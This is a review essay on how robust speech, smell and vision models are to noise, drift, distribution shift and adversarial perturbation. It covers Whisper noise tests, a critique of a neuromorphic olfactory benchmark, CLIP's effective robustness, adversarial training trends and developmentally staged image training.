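Tests of speech recognisers state the noise as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). If speech has power *p*ₛ, the noise has power

$$p_n = \frac{p_s}{10^{\,\mathrm{SNR}/10}}$$

At 10 dB the speech is ten times as powerful as the noise, at 0 dB they are equally powerful, and at −5 dB the noise is about three times as powerful as the speech. The usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.

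OpenAI trained the original version of Whisper, its family of speech recognisers, on 680,000 hours of varied audio. In *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026), adding white noise at 0 dB to 200 clean recordings of read speech raised the error rate of Whisper Large-v3 from 4.21% to 15.34% and that of Whisper Small from 4.72% to 27.73%. Both models start from fixed mel features, although Large-v3 uses more bands, so most of the difference in noise probably comes from the size and training of the learned part.

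Newer recognisers may do better. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) reports that Parakeet's error rate rose from 1.92% in near-silence to 4.82% at 0 dB and 12.21% at −5 dB. These are the developers' own results, measured with music and everyday noises instead of white noise, so they can't be compared fairly with Whisper's. Canary made slightly fewer errors with faint background noise than with almost none (2.01% against 2.18%), probably because much of its training audio was noisy.

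Training on noise can reduce accuracy on clean speech, at least for small models. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) compared versions of Whisper trained on Javanese with and without added noise. The smallest model made too many errors to be of much use either way. Noise training lowered its error rate at 0 dB from 101% to 91% but raised it on clean speech from 60% to 65%.

Echoes are another common problem. *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026) found that they added 2.3 percentage points to Large-v3's error rate and 15.5 to the smallest model's. However, Large-v3 already got 29% of words wrong without echoes, far more than in other tests, so the ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

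Accuracy in quiet can also be a poor guide to which system to use. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared systems that process speech directly with pipelines in which Whisper transcribes speech for a language model. In judging sentiment, Google's Gemini beat one pipeline by 2 points in quiet but lost to it by 5.6 points with other voices babbling at 0 dB.

A later stage can also compensate for the recogniser's errors. *SQuTR* (2026) tested search by spoken question and found that the smallest Whisper model with search by meaning did better than Whisper Large-v3 with search by keyword. Both kinds of search held up at 10 dB but got much worse at 0 dB.

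These results suggest that a recogniser can become fairly robust to noise without a faithful model of the cochlea. A better model might still help, because the experiments varied the recogniser's size, training and later stages, but not its front-end. A proper test would put cochlear, mel and learned filters in front of the same network, train all three versions on the same recordings, and test them in noises that were not in those recordings.

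### A circuit copied from the olfactory bulb

Most smell receptors in the nose respond to many substances, as do cheap electronic gas sensors, so an animal or a machine has to identify an odour from the pattern of responses across all its receptors or sensors. Other odours in the air compete for the same receptors and disturb the pattern.

In *Rapid online learning and robust recall in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit*, Imam and Cleland (2019) built a network modelled on the olfactory bulb, the first part of a mammal's brain to process smell. They ran it on Loihi, an Intel chip whose artificial neurons communicate by brief pulses called spikes. Each of 72 gas sensors drives one "mitral cell", which fires earlier within a short, repeating cycle when the reading is stronger, so the network represents an odour as a pattern of spike times.

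Mitral cells excite granule cells across the network, and each granule cell delays the spikes of a single mitral cell. During learning, a granule cell strengthens its inputs from the mitral cells that fired just before it and weakens the rest, until it responds to only one combination of mitral cells. The network also adjusts each delay to end when the sensor's own signal would have made the mitral cell fire.

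These delays let the network repair a damaged pattern. The intact sensors activate some of the granule cells that learned the odour, and those cells move spikes towards the learned times. The improved pattern then activates more of the right granule cells, and the process repeats for five cycles. Each new odour gets 360 fresh granule cells, five for every mitral cell. Trained cells stop changing, so learning a new odour doesn't erase an old one.

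Imam and Cleland trained the network on one sample of each of ten gases. They then replaced 60% of the sensor readings, about 43 of the 72, with random values. This imitates background odours that activate some receptors and block others, as *A Systematic Framework for Olfactory Bulb Signal Transformations* explains. An odour counted as identified if the similarity between the network's final pattern and a learned one exceeded 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, the network performed well until more than 60% of the readings were replaced.

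The circuit also beat several standard methods, including an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct clean inputs. With one clean sample per odour, the autoencoder did much worse. It needed 3,000 noisy samples per odour to match the circuit, and with still more training it did better. So the circuit's built-in structure replaced a lot of data, but didn't raise the limit on what a network could learn.

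### Had the circuit learned to recognise odours?

Readings from metal-oxide gas sensors drift over weeks and months, even in clean air. The recordings in this experiment covered about nine months, with each gas recorded in its own batch, so the state of the sensors revealed the date of a recording, and therefore the gas. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (2021) found that at least 17 publications had used the dataset as a benchmark and judged their results probably "severely overoptimistic".

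In *Limitations in odour recognition and generalisation in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit*, Dennler, van Schaik and Schmuker (2024) reran the circuit with its original code and reproduced the main result for toluene. The circuit "recognised" toluene just as well when they gave it readings from 15 seconds into each recording, five seconds before any gas entered the wind tunnel.

The original test had another weakness. In most cases Imam and Cleland tested the circuit on the recording it had learned from, with noise added, so about 29 of the 72 readings were the same as in training. The dataset contains 20 separate recordings for most gases, and when Dennler and colleagues trained the circuit on one and tested it on another, it could no longer identify the noisy samples. After they subtracted each sensor's clean-air reading to reduce the effect of drift, it failed even without added noise.

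They also wrote a few lines of code that store the ten training samples and pick the one with the most readings identical to the test sample's. This code matched or beat the circuit on the circuit's own task. They concede that such a method would be useless for recognising real odours, so a test it can pass isn't a good test of smell.

In their reply to the critique, Moyal, Imam and Cleland (2024) accept that the dataset has these flaws and that the circuit fails on new recordings. They say neither matters for their claim, which was about restoring a learned pattern under interference. The sensors were spread across the tunnel, so each new release of gas reached them in a different mix of concentrations, which in effect added a huge amount of noise. In an animal, earlier processing would compensate for concentration, but they had left that stage out. *Heterogeneous quantization regularizes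 spiking neural network activity* (2024) describes one version of that stage, in which several mitral cells with different sensitivities share each sensor.

Their objections to the simple matching code are stronger. It cannot reject a sample as unknown, so it classified all 100 sets of random readings as known odours, while the circuit rejected 99. Raising every reading by one step made the code fail on all ten gases. When Moyal and colleagues gave it a better measure of distance and the circuit's threshold of 0.75, it identified only 8.2% of noisy samples.

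That 8.2% is weaker evidence against the matching code than it looks. The circuit repairs a sample before comparing it with the threshold, whereas the matching code compares the damaged sample directly, so a threshold of 0.75 is far too strict for it. Neither side tried a simple matcher with a threshold chosen for noisy samples, so it is hard to say by how much the circuit would beat one.

The reply defends the circuit as a memory that repairs patterns, and I see no good reason to doubt that description. But Imam and Cleland also wrote that the circuit "generalizes broadly beyond experience", and the new recordings contradict that claim. The circuit is robust when readings are randomly replaced, but not when the same gas is released a second time.

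The evidence from vision is better in this respect. The networks with a simulated visual cortex learned from one set of photographs and were tested on corrupted versions of others, so they couldn't succeed by memorizing individual pictures. The tests also compared them with data augmentation, a strong engineered alternative.

### Later designs for smell

Two studies from 2026 use more demanding tests. Dong, Li and Yajima (2026), in *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, combined a similar olfactory circuit with a reservoir, a network with fixed internal connections and a trainable output. Both parts kept learning without labels as the sensors drifted. In simulations of gradual drift, random drift, failing sensors and abrupt changes, the combination did better than a reservoir alone with the same total of 1,236 neurons, so the advantage didn't come from having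 more neurons. They also tested the methods on real recordings covering 36 months, but they compared each method on the gas it handled best, which gives little evidence of how the methods would rank on all six gases.

Juny Pina, Greatorex and Chicca (2026), in *Online gas classification at the edge*, copied insects instead. Their network turns sensor readings *x* into a long code of zeros and ones:

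$$z = H_k(W^{T}x)$$

*W* is a fixed random matrix of zeros and ones, so each unit sums a random subset of the inputs. *H*ₖ sets the *k* largest sums to 1 and the rest to 0. Similar readings produce overlapping codes, and a simple learning rule then links the codes to gases.

The researchers presented the gases in random order, which broke the link between gas and date. They presented each gas for only 20 seconds, so the sensors were usually still responding to the previous one. The comparison methods were linear and more flexible non-linear support vector machines, a standard type of classifier. The table gives accuracy in percent.

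| Method | Single gases | Including mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Insect-style network | 88.1 | 64.5 |
| Linear classifier | 92.3 | 56.3 |
| Non-linear classifier | 94.0 | 80.0 |
| Insect-style code, output trained by gradient descent | 95.2 | 79.1 |

The random code works about as well as a good engineered method, but only with a conventionally trained output. With the insect-style learning rule, the network does worse than the non-linear classifier on both tasks, by almost 16 points when there are mixtures. Its advantages are low power use and fast learning from few examples. It reached 80% on single gases after seven presentations of each. The test also can't show robustness to long-term drift, because its 900 presentations of 20 seconds each last only five hours in total.

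Juny Pina and colleagues also ran the output stage on a low-power chip to detect carbon monoxide. It was right 74.6% of the time, but a detector that never reported carbon monoxide would have scored about 67%, because two thirds of the test exposures were to the other gases.

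## How much robustness comes from training, and how much from architecture?

PRIME's data augmentation protected ResNet-50 against corruptions far better than EVNet's biological front-end did. This suggests that training matters more than architecture, but comparisons between published networks usually cannot confirm it because the networks differ in several ways at once. For example, a transformer from 2021 and a convolutional network from 2015 differ in size, training images and training procedure as well as architecture. Researchers can separate these influences only by changing one and holding the others fixed.

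### Accuracy beyond what the trend predicts

A network that recognises more ordinary photographs usually recognises more unusual ones too. Higher accuracy under a shift therefore doesn't have to mean that the network copes better with the shift itself. For many shifts that occur in real data, the two accuracies fall close to a straight line across networks, as *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) explains, provided that both use the logit scale:

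$$\mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The fraction is the odds of a right answer, so an accuracy of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. Effective robustness is the accuracy that a network *f* achieves beyond what the line predicts:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

Here β is the accuracy on shifted pictures predicted by a line through the results of standard networks. Suppose a shift divides standard networks' odds of being right by three. A network that gets 90% of ordinary pictures right has odds of 9 to 1, so the line predicts odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, on the shifted pictures. If it scores 75%, its effective robustness is zero. For a network that gets 75% of ordinary pictures right, the line predicts 50%. If this second network scores 60%, its effective robustness is 10 points, but the first is still the better choice for shifted pictures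 because it gets 75% of them right.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They separated synthetic shifts, made by altering images with software, from natural ones, which come from variation in real data. Robustness to noise, artificial weather or attacks often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts, and most techniques for improving robustness did not help with them. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases, though most of the drop in accuracy remained. Because the models already existed and differed in many ways, the survey could identify promising ones but not explain why they did well.

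### How CLIP left the trend

OpenAI's CLIP scored well above the line. It has one network for pictures and one for text, and it learns from pictures on the web and their captions. Its contrastive loss trains it to match each picture with its own caption instead of the captions of other pictures. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a short description of each category and chooses the closest, so it can work "zero-shot", without any training on ImageNet's labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) compared zero-shot CLIP with ImageNet models on seven natural shifts and found that CLIP reduced the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75%.

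CLIP differed from earlier models in its captions, its loss, and the amount and variety of its training data, and any of these could have made it more robust. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) used controlled experiments to trace the gain mainly to the distribution of the training images. The amount of data was fairly easy to rule out, because training on a random subset of the same collection lowers a model's accuracy but leaves it on the trend line. Captions were not essential either, since *Interpreting CLIP* reports that a model trained without any language supervision matched CLIP's effective robustness. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) reports that further training on a target dataset can raise a model's accuracy there while making it less robust to shifts.

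*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) gives a more specific explanation of robustness to drawings and other renditions. It compares CLIP models trained on different parts of LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, a model trained only on natural images had much less effective robustness than one trained on renditions, and was close to an ordinary ImageNet model in this respect. The choice of training images made hardly any difference on test sets of natural photographs.

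CLIP seems to handle drawings well largely because it has seen many drawings. This supports Hasson and colleagues' view that broad training data can make unfamiliar conditions familiar. It also makes effective robustness harder to interpret, because sketches are a much larger shift for a network trained only on ImageNet photographs than for CLIP. The two networks' scores therefore measure responses to different amounts of novelty.

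Models that answer questions about pictures are still not robust, despite large and varied training sets. *HumaniBench* (2025) altered its test pictures and found that every model did substantially worse. GPT-4o fell from 65.9% to 40.8%, Gemini 2.0 Flash from 60.4% to 39.0%, and Phi-4 from 72.1% to 44.4%. LLaVA-v1.6 kept the largest share of its original accuracy, at 77.5%. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the figures are weak evidence about today's best systems. But *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) warns that models with strong results on everyday photographs may still get much worse on medical images, charts or unusual lighting.

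The share of accuracy that a model keeps differs from effective robustness, which is measured against a trend line through many comparable models. Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, so they can't tell whether an altered picture is new to it.

### A century of school portraits

CLIP's developers had enormous amounts of data. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) compared architectures on a far smaller dataset of 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013. Each network had to label the student as male or female, so guessing would be right about half the time. Hairstyles, clothes and photographs changed over the century. The researchers trained each network on all portraits up to a given year, tested it on later ones, and repeated this for every year with enough pictures.

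The researchers trained four families of network from scratch: fully connected networks (MLPs), convolutional networks (CNNs), ResNets, which are deeper convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers, and vision transformers (ViTs). The CNNs and ResNets have the strongest spatial priors. Each family came in three sizes, from under 100,000 weights to about 2 million. The researchers also tested nine encoders, which are networks already trained on other picture collections. They froze the encoders' weights and trained only a final layer on the portraits.

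The table gives average accuracy on later years, in percent, and the drop in points from accuracy in the last year of training.

| Network | Later years | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Large CNN | 79.0 | 13.7 |
| Large ResNet | 76.1 | 13.9 |
| Large MLP | 72.7 | 12.2 |
| Frozen ConvNeXt (convolutional) | 70.6 | 9.2 |
| Frozen CLIP | 64.1 | 9.1 |
| Small MLP | 62.3 | 7.1 |
| Large ViT | 60.3 | 8.0 |
| Frozen DINOv3 (transformer) | 57.9 | 7.9 |

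Holzinger and Colletti conclude that a stronger prior makes a network more accurate at first but quicker to degrade, because the features it learns are specific to their time. Their maps of which pixels mattered most seem to fit this. When the training period was extended from 1950 to 1970, the CNN came to rely on a compact area around the eyes, while the MLP used the whole picture, including the background.

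The practical advice in *Drift Happens* is less convincing. The paper warns that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust in use, but the large CNN was also the most accurate on later years. Someone who needs correct labels would choose it over the small MLP, whose accuracy dropped less because it started lower. Which of the two is more stable depends on the measure. The small MLP lost about 37% of its advantage over guessing and the large CNN about 32%, but the CNN's odds of being correct fell by a factor of about 3.4, compared with 1.4 for the MLP.

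The drop also varied widely between periods. Among networks trained on portraits up to 1944, ViTs dropped by 20.3 points and frozen encoders by 21.4, compared with 16.7 for CNNs. Among networks trained on portraits up to 1978, every family was more accurate on later portraits than on those from 1978, so the later portraits must have been easier. Networks trained only on portraits from 1905 were close to chance on later years, whatever their design.

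This experiment shows that architecture can matter a great deal when training data are scarce. The networks trained from scratch all learned from the same portraits, and the large versions had similar numbers of weights, yet the CNN was 6 points more accurate on later years than the MLP and almost 19 points more accurate than the ViT. Some of the ViT's disadvantage may come from the shared training recipe. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) notes that transformers need their own recipes, with heavy data augmentation, because their prior is so weak.

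The frozen encoders did surprisingly badly given how much data they were trained on. But the portraits were just 32 pixels wide, and only the encoders' final layer could adapt, so the results don't show that broad pretraining is useless for this kind of shift.

Holzinger and Colletti found a similar pattern when networks predicted star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews. A frozen language encoder was the steadiest model, but a small transformer trained on the reviews predicted later ratings more accurately.

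### Which designs resist random noise?

Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, looked at individual parts of networks instead of whole families. They tested 1,174 published models on ImageNet pictures with and without Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel value by a random amount, and counted a model as more robust if it ranked higher with noise than without. These models tended to have larger filters or patches at the first stage, smaller input pictures, and ordinary training on labels instead of CLIP's training.

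Large patches could plausibly help by averaging out noise. A transformer's first stage turns each patch into a list of weighted sums. If it roughly averages the pixels, doubling the patch's width lets it average four times as many, which cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter. But larger patches also lose detail, and a model can move up the ranking and still be inaccurate. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of versions of one mid-sized transformer. The larger pretraining set is ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 categories.

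| Pretraining | Patch width | No noise | Noise | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 pixels | 79.2 | 62.2 | 375 |
| None | 32 pixels | 74.9 | 58.4 | 506 |
| ImageNet-21k | 8 pixels | 85.8 | 73.5 | 27 |
| ImageNet-21k | 16 pixels | 84.5 | 71.2 | 65 |
| ImageNet-21k | 32 pixels | 80.7 | 65.3 | 327 |

The version that gained 506 places was the least accurate of the five on noisy pictures. With extra pretraining, smaller patches gave better results with and without noise. The noise divided the odds of a right answer by about 2.2 at all three patch sizes, so by this rough measure patch size made almost no difference to robustness. Kim and colleagues recommend the pretrained version with 32-pixel patches as an example of a robust model, even though the one with 8-pixel patches was 8 points more accurate on noisy pictures. With 16-pixel patches, extra pretraining raised accuracy under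 noise by 9 points, far more than any benefit from changing the patches.

Somewhat better evidence suggests that smaller input images improve robustness. In one pair of pretrained transformers, accuracy under noise was 60.9% with images 224 pixels wide and 54.9% with images 384 pixels wide, although the larger images gave better results without noise. In other pairs the difference was tiny.

Kim and colleagues also ran controlled experiments, which are better evidence about architecture than a ranking of published models. An ordinary ResNet-50 shrinks its early signals by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. Average pooling keeps the mean instead. If each of *k* values has independent noise with variance σ², the variance of their mean is

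$$\mathrm{Var}\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(s_i+\eta_i)\Big]=\frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

where *sᵢ* is a true value and *ηᵢ* its noise. With four values, averaging halves the typical size of the noise. Max pooling tends to select whichever value the noise has raised the most. If the four true values are equal, the result is too high by about one standard deviation on average.

Replacing max pooling with average pooling in a ResNet-50 trained on small datasets raised accuracy on noisy images from 27.3% to 43.1% for aircraft types and from 42.2% to 51.2% for cars. For bird species, the change in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance variation. A small change in architecture can therefore greatly improve robustness to noise, but the size of the gain depends on the task.

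The same researchers attribute CLIP's weakness under noise mostly to preprocessing. Before an image enters a network, software usually subtracts a constant from each pixel value and divides the result by another constant. CLIP divides by about 0.26, while many other transformers divide by 0.5, so the noise reaches CLIP's network almost twice as large. But the picture is magnified equally, so the difference in scaling alone doesn't explain why CLIP would handle noise worse.

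Their experiments show that the constants matter. After further training on pet breeds, CLIP got 70.2% of noisy pictures right with its own constants and 77.3% with the other constants. A transformer trained on ImageNet labels got 89.2%, so most of the gap remained. A CLIP model also trained on ImageNet labels improved from 76.3% to 87.2%, which nearly closed the gap. CLIP's earlier training therefore also seems to affect how well it copes with noise. Its advantage on natural shifts and renditions does not extend to every kind of difference.

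### Are transformers more robust than convolutional networks?

Early tests favoured transformers. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) found that vision transformers with enough pretraining were generally at least as robust to altered pictures as comparable ResNets. But transformers were usually trained with newer recipes, which could explain the difference. These recipes include RandAugment, which randomly alters the training pictures, and CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another and mixes their labels.

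Bai and colleagues tested this in 2021 by training a small transformer and a ResNet-50 with the same schedule, optimiser and augmentation. As *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) summarises their results, the two models were then equally robust to attacks. The transformer still did better on ImageNet-C, on the unusually difficult photographs in ImageNet-A, and on pictures repainted in other styles. Bai and colleagues attributed this advantage to self-attention, which lets each image patch draw on the others.

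*Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (2022) reached a similar conclusion. The newer training recipe produced most of the improvement in robustness and also helped ResNet-50 significantly, but transformers kept an advantage when both kinds of network used it. The claim that transformers are more robust holds fairly well for corruptions, though in a weaker form than people first believed. It does not hold for attacks, and the school portraits suggest that it can fail badly with little training data.

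A training recipe that helps with one kind of difference may not suit another. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* reports that the heavy augmentation usually used to train transformers is not the best choice for adversarial training.

### Do robust networks make errors as people do?

Accuracy doesn't show whether a network degrades in the same way as a person. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compares people's errors with those of 18 published networks. It uses about 168,000 answers from earlier experiments in which people sorted pictures into 16 categories. The experiments used 12 kinds of alteration, including noise, blur and low contrast.

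The researchers treated each person or network as a channel that passes on information about the true category. From its pattern of errors, they inferred a cost ρ for each possible confusion. For example, a system that often mistakes dogs for cats but almost never for aeroplanes would have a low cost for the first error and a high cost for the other. They then calculated how much information the answers must carry to keep the average cost below a limit *D*:

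$$R(D)=\min_{q(y\mid x):\ \mathbb{E}[\rho(x,y)]\le D} I(X;Y)$$

Here *x* is the true category, *y* the answer, *q* the probability of each answer given each true category, and *I* the information that *x* and *y* share. A higher limit requires less information, so the curve falls from left to right. The researchers measured the curve's slope, its curvature (how much the slope varies along it), and the area under it. They interpret a steep, strongly curved line as a sign of brittle perception.

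Most families of network had steeper and more curved lines than people, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. CLIP was about as accurate as people, but its line was steeper and more curved. In networks that base their decisions on small local features, curvature was about 29 times the human value. Only vision transformers were statistically indistinguishable from people in curvature. Because the study compared published models, these differences could come from training instead of architecture. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) separately varied a transformer's size, amount of training and type of training pictures, but it measured similarity to brain activity instead of robustness.

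The study's comparison of training methods gives clearer evidence because all the networks shared the ResNet-50 architecture. Networks trained on one or several kinds of corruption were more accurate than people, but their curvature was below the human level. Networks trained on a distorted set of pictures came closer to people in slope and curvature but were less accurate. Training can therefore change how a network fails without changing its architecture, and it can make a network more accurate than people without making it more like them.

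Curvature is less clearly a measure of brittleness. If it were one, networks with high curvature should lose accuracy suddenly as damage to the image increases. Caglar and colleagues found this for noise and similar corruptions, but the opposite for low contrast and scrambled pictures. The area under the curve was a better guide, since systems with more area lost accuracy more gradually. An engineer who wants a network to work in fog has no obvious reason to prefer human-like curvature to higher accuracy.

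### How far adversarial training has come

Adversarial training makes networks far more robust to attacks. Without it, networks of either design get almost nothing right at the standard attack budgets. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best accuracy under attack for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) raised it to 73.7%, with 93.7% accuracy on unaltered pictures.

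That result took 500 million training samples, or 10,000 for every picture in CIFAR-10's training set. The need for so many samples fits the toy example of noisy patterns, in which resisting attacks took far more data than ordinary accuracy did. A network trained only on artificial pictures still reached 71.7%, but using such pictures can hide how much real data went into a result. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a million generated pictures that their makers had filtered with a model trained on 940 million images.

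Smaller networks and harder tasks give much worse results. The table shows accuracy in percent for three adversarially trained networks, with AutoAttack as the attack. CIFAR-100 has tiny pictures in 100 categories. The first row is the large network trained with 500 million samples, and the other two come from *Robust Alignment* (2026), which tested AWP, an established method, on a small network.

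| Network and task | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Large, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 73.7 |
| Small, CIFAR-10 | 81.1 | 50.1 |
| Small, CIFAR-100 | 54.1 | 25.2 |

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes this as a common trade-off. In the comparison by Piper and colleagues, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 13 points. A designer has to decide whether protection against attacks is worth that many extra errors on unaltered pictures.

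Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. Each step of an attack needs about as much as an ordinary training step, so training against ten-step attacks takes roughly eleven times as long. Training against single-step attacks is much faster but can give almost no protection. On pictures of human tissue, one such method had an accuracy of 74.9% without an attack but only 1.9% under AutoAttack. *SORA* (2026), a newer single-step method, reached 84.9% and 35.5%. On pictures from 100 ImageNet categories, SORA's accuracy was 57.3% without an attack and 18.6% under an attack with a budget of 8/255.

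### Can more computation finish the job?

Debenedetti and colleagues found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. They also had trouble reproducing some of the best published results exactly, which suggests those methods depend on small details of the training setup.

Some earlier training used computation inefficiently. *Adversarial Robustness Limits* used measured trends to choose a better balance between network size and amount of data. The resulting network, with 79 million weights, beat the previous best, which had 267 million, by about one point while using less than a third of the computation. Going further, to 73.7%, took a larger network and still more training. These were controlled changes to size and data, so they are good evidence that both matter, but the improvements are small for the computation they required.

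The same slowdown occurs with certified robustness, where a mathematical proof guarantees that no perturbation within the budget can change the label. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, each doubling of the dataset helped less than the last, and longer training also brought diminishing gains. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reviews the research on vision and notes that scale alone does not appear to be a full solution.

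### Protection that doesn't carry over

Even a network that resists nearly all attacks within its budget may have little protection against other changes. An attacker with the usual CIFAR-10 budget can shift all 3,072 values in a picture by 8 steps out of 255. The ℓ2 size of that change is

$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74$$

Turning one black pixel white has almost the same ℓ2 size, 1.73, but shifts three values by 255 steps each. Training against the first kind of change does not guarantee robustness to the second, to common corruptions or to natural shifts. In the comparison by Piper and colleagues, adversarial training made ResNet-50 less accurate on common corruptions. Taori and colleagues found that resistance to attacks rarely helped with natural shifts.

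Robustness to natural shifts provides little protection against attacks. LLaVA processes images with a CLIP encoder, so it benefits from the varied training data that made CLIP unusually robust to such shifts. Yet in *MMDT* (2025), attacks on one version of LLaVA succeeded 99.6% of the time in object recognition, compared with 50.4% for the same kind of attack on Qwen-VL, a model from Alibaba.

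## Do staged training and continued adaptation make perception more robust?

Most training methods show a network the same kind of images throughout training, whereas children learn to see while their vision is still developing. A newborn's vision is blurred, low in contrast and poor in colour, and it takes years to mature. Several groups have given networks similarly limited images early in training to test whether this makes them more robust. Others let a network keep changing after training, much as an adult's eyes keep adjusting to the light.

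### Blurred pictures first

A child who can't see fine detail has to recognise a face from its overall layout. This may be why children who missed that stage because of cataracts later had trouble judging the spacing of facial features. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* recounts how researchers tested the idea in networks and disagreed early on. Vogelsang and colleagues published *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity* in 2018, and Katzhendler and Weinshall answered a year later with *Potential upside of high initial visual acuity*. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* then reported that early blur helped a network learn everyday categories, such as "dog" rather than "poodle".

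Blurring training pictures can also help when the amount of blur follows no fixed order. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong blurred each picture by a random amount, up to a width of 8 pixels. According to *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network*, this kind of training makes networks more robust to noise.

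Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) followed human development much more closely in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They collected measurements of people's vision from birth to age 25, fitted smooth curves to them, and used the curves to degrade the training pictures. Each pass through the data represents a certain number of months of life, and its pictures look roughly as they would to a person of that age.

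The first of three alterations is blur. Its width in pixels is

$$\sigma = \frac{4\cdot(20/600)\cdot w}{100\,x}$$

where *w* is the width of the picture and *x* is visual acuity written as a fraction. Someone with 20/600 vision, which is roughly a newborn's, has to stand 20 feet away to see what a normal adult sees from 600. For a picture 224 pixels wide, the blur is about 9 pixels at 20/600 and only 0.3 pixels at 20/20. The second alteration mixes the picture with a grey copy of itself, and the share of colour grows with age.

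The third alteration imitates poor sensitivity to contrast. Software splits the picture into waves, from coarse to fine, and deletes every wave whose power falls below a threshold:

$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(\lfloor t/\lambda\rfloor,\,1)}$$

*P*ₘₐₓ is the power of the strongest wave, *C*ₜ is a person's sensitivity at *t* months on a scale from 0 to 1, β sets the threshold at birth, and λ controls how quickly it falls. With β = 0.0001 and a sensitivity of zero, the network receives only waves with at least one ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. When sensitivity reaches 1, the threshold is zero and the network receives the whole picture.

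The researchers tried 48 combinations of settings on a small set of pictures and chose three, one favouring accuracy, one favouring shape bias and one in between. The accuracy variant covers four months of development per pass, so it completes 25 years in 75 of its 300 passes. The balanced variant covers two months per pass, and the shape variant covers one, so the shape variant takes all 300 passes to complete the 25 years.

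### What the diet changed

The main tests used ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on it reached 62.99% accuracy with a shape bias of 0.34. The accuracy variant was slightly more accurate, at 65.03%, and more than doubled the shape bias to 0.70. The balanced variant had a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The shape variant reached a shape bias of 0.90, about the level of a four-year-old child.

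These shape-bias figures may be slightly too high, because Lu and colleagues used the same type of cue-conflict test to choose their training settings. But they chose those settings on the small dataset, and the pattern was the same on ecoset and ImageNet without retuning. They also found more shape bias in each of eight other architectures, including two vision transformers, so the effect doesn't depend on convolution.

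They tested the balanced variant on 16 kinds of damage. At high severity, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate on damage such as pixelation and missing pixels. The gains on blur are the least surprising because the network had trained on blurred pictures, although the ordinary network had also seen some random blur. The gains on noise are better evidence of general robustness because the diet contains no noise. The weather tests covered rain, drizzle, snow and icy windows but not fog, the condition VOneNet and EVNet handled worst.

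The evidence on attacks is much more limited. Under projected gradient descent, the diet raised accuracy from 11% to 39%, but the largest perturbation allowed was 0.001, which is a quarter of one step on the 255-step scale and a sixteenth of the usual limit for ImageNet. Gradient masking seems unlikely to explain the gain, because the finished network is an ordinary ResNet-50 with no added noise. However, the test doesn't show that the diet protects against attacks of the standard size.

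Lu and colleagues also describe the diet as a competitive alternative to adversarial training. They report that it took less than a quarter of the computing time and did better on "black-box attacks". In their study this term covers Gaussian, uniform and salt-and-pepper noise, which are common corruptions, not attacks. Adversarially trained networks did well against gradient-based attacks.

### Does the order matter?

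A network trained on blurred, grey and faint pictures might become more robust simply because its training data were more varied. To test this, the researchers trained a network on the same degradations in shuffled order. From a simulated age of 20 months, its shape bias stayed below that of the network trained in the natural order. They did not make the same comparison for robustness.

Cai, Lin and colleagues also tested robustness in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025). They trained networks without labels on videos of objects from ten categories, using separate schedules for colour and blur. The table shows a ResNet's mean corruption error (lower is better) under four versions of the colour schedule.

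| Colour during training | Corruption error |
|---|---|
| Grey at first, then colour | 84.8 |
| The same pictures in shuffled order | 87.3 |
| Full colour throughout | 90.8 |
| Colour at first, then grey | 94.1 |

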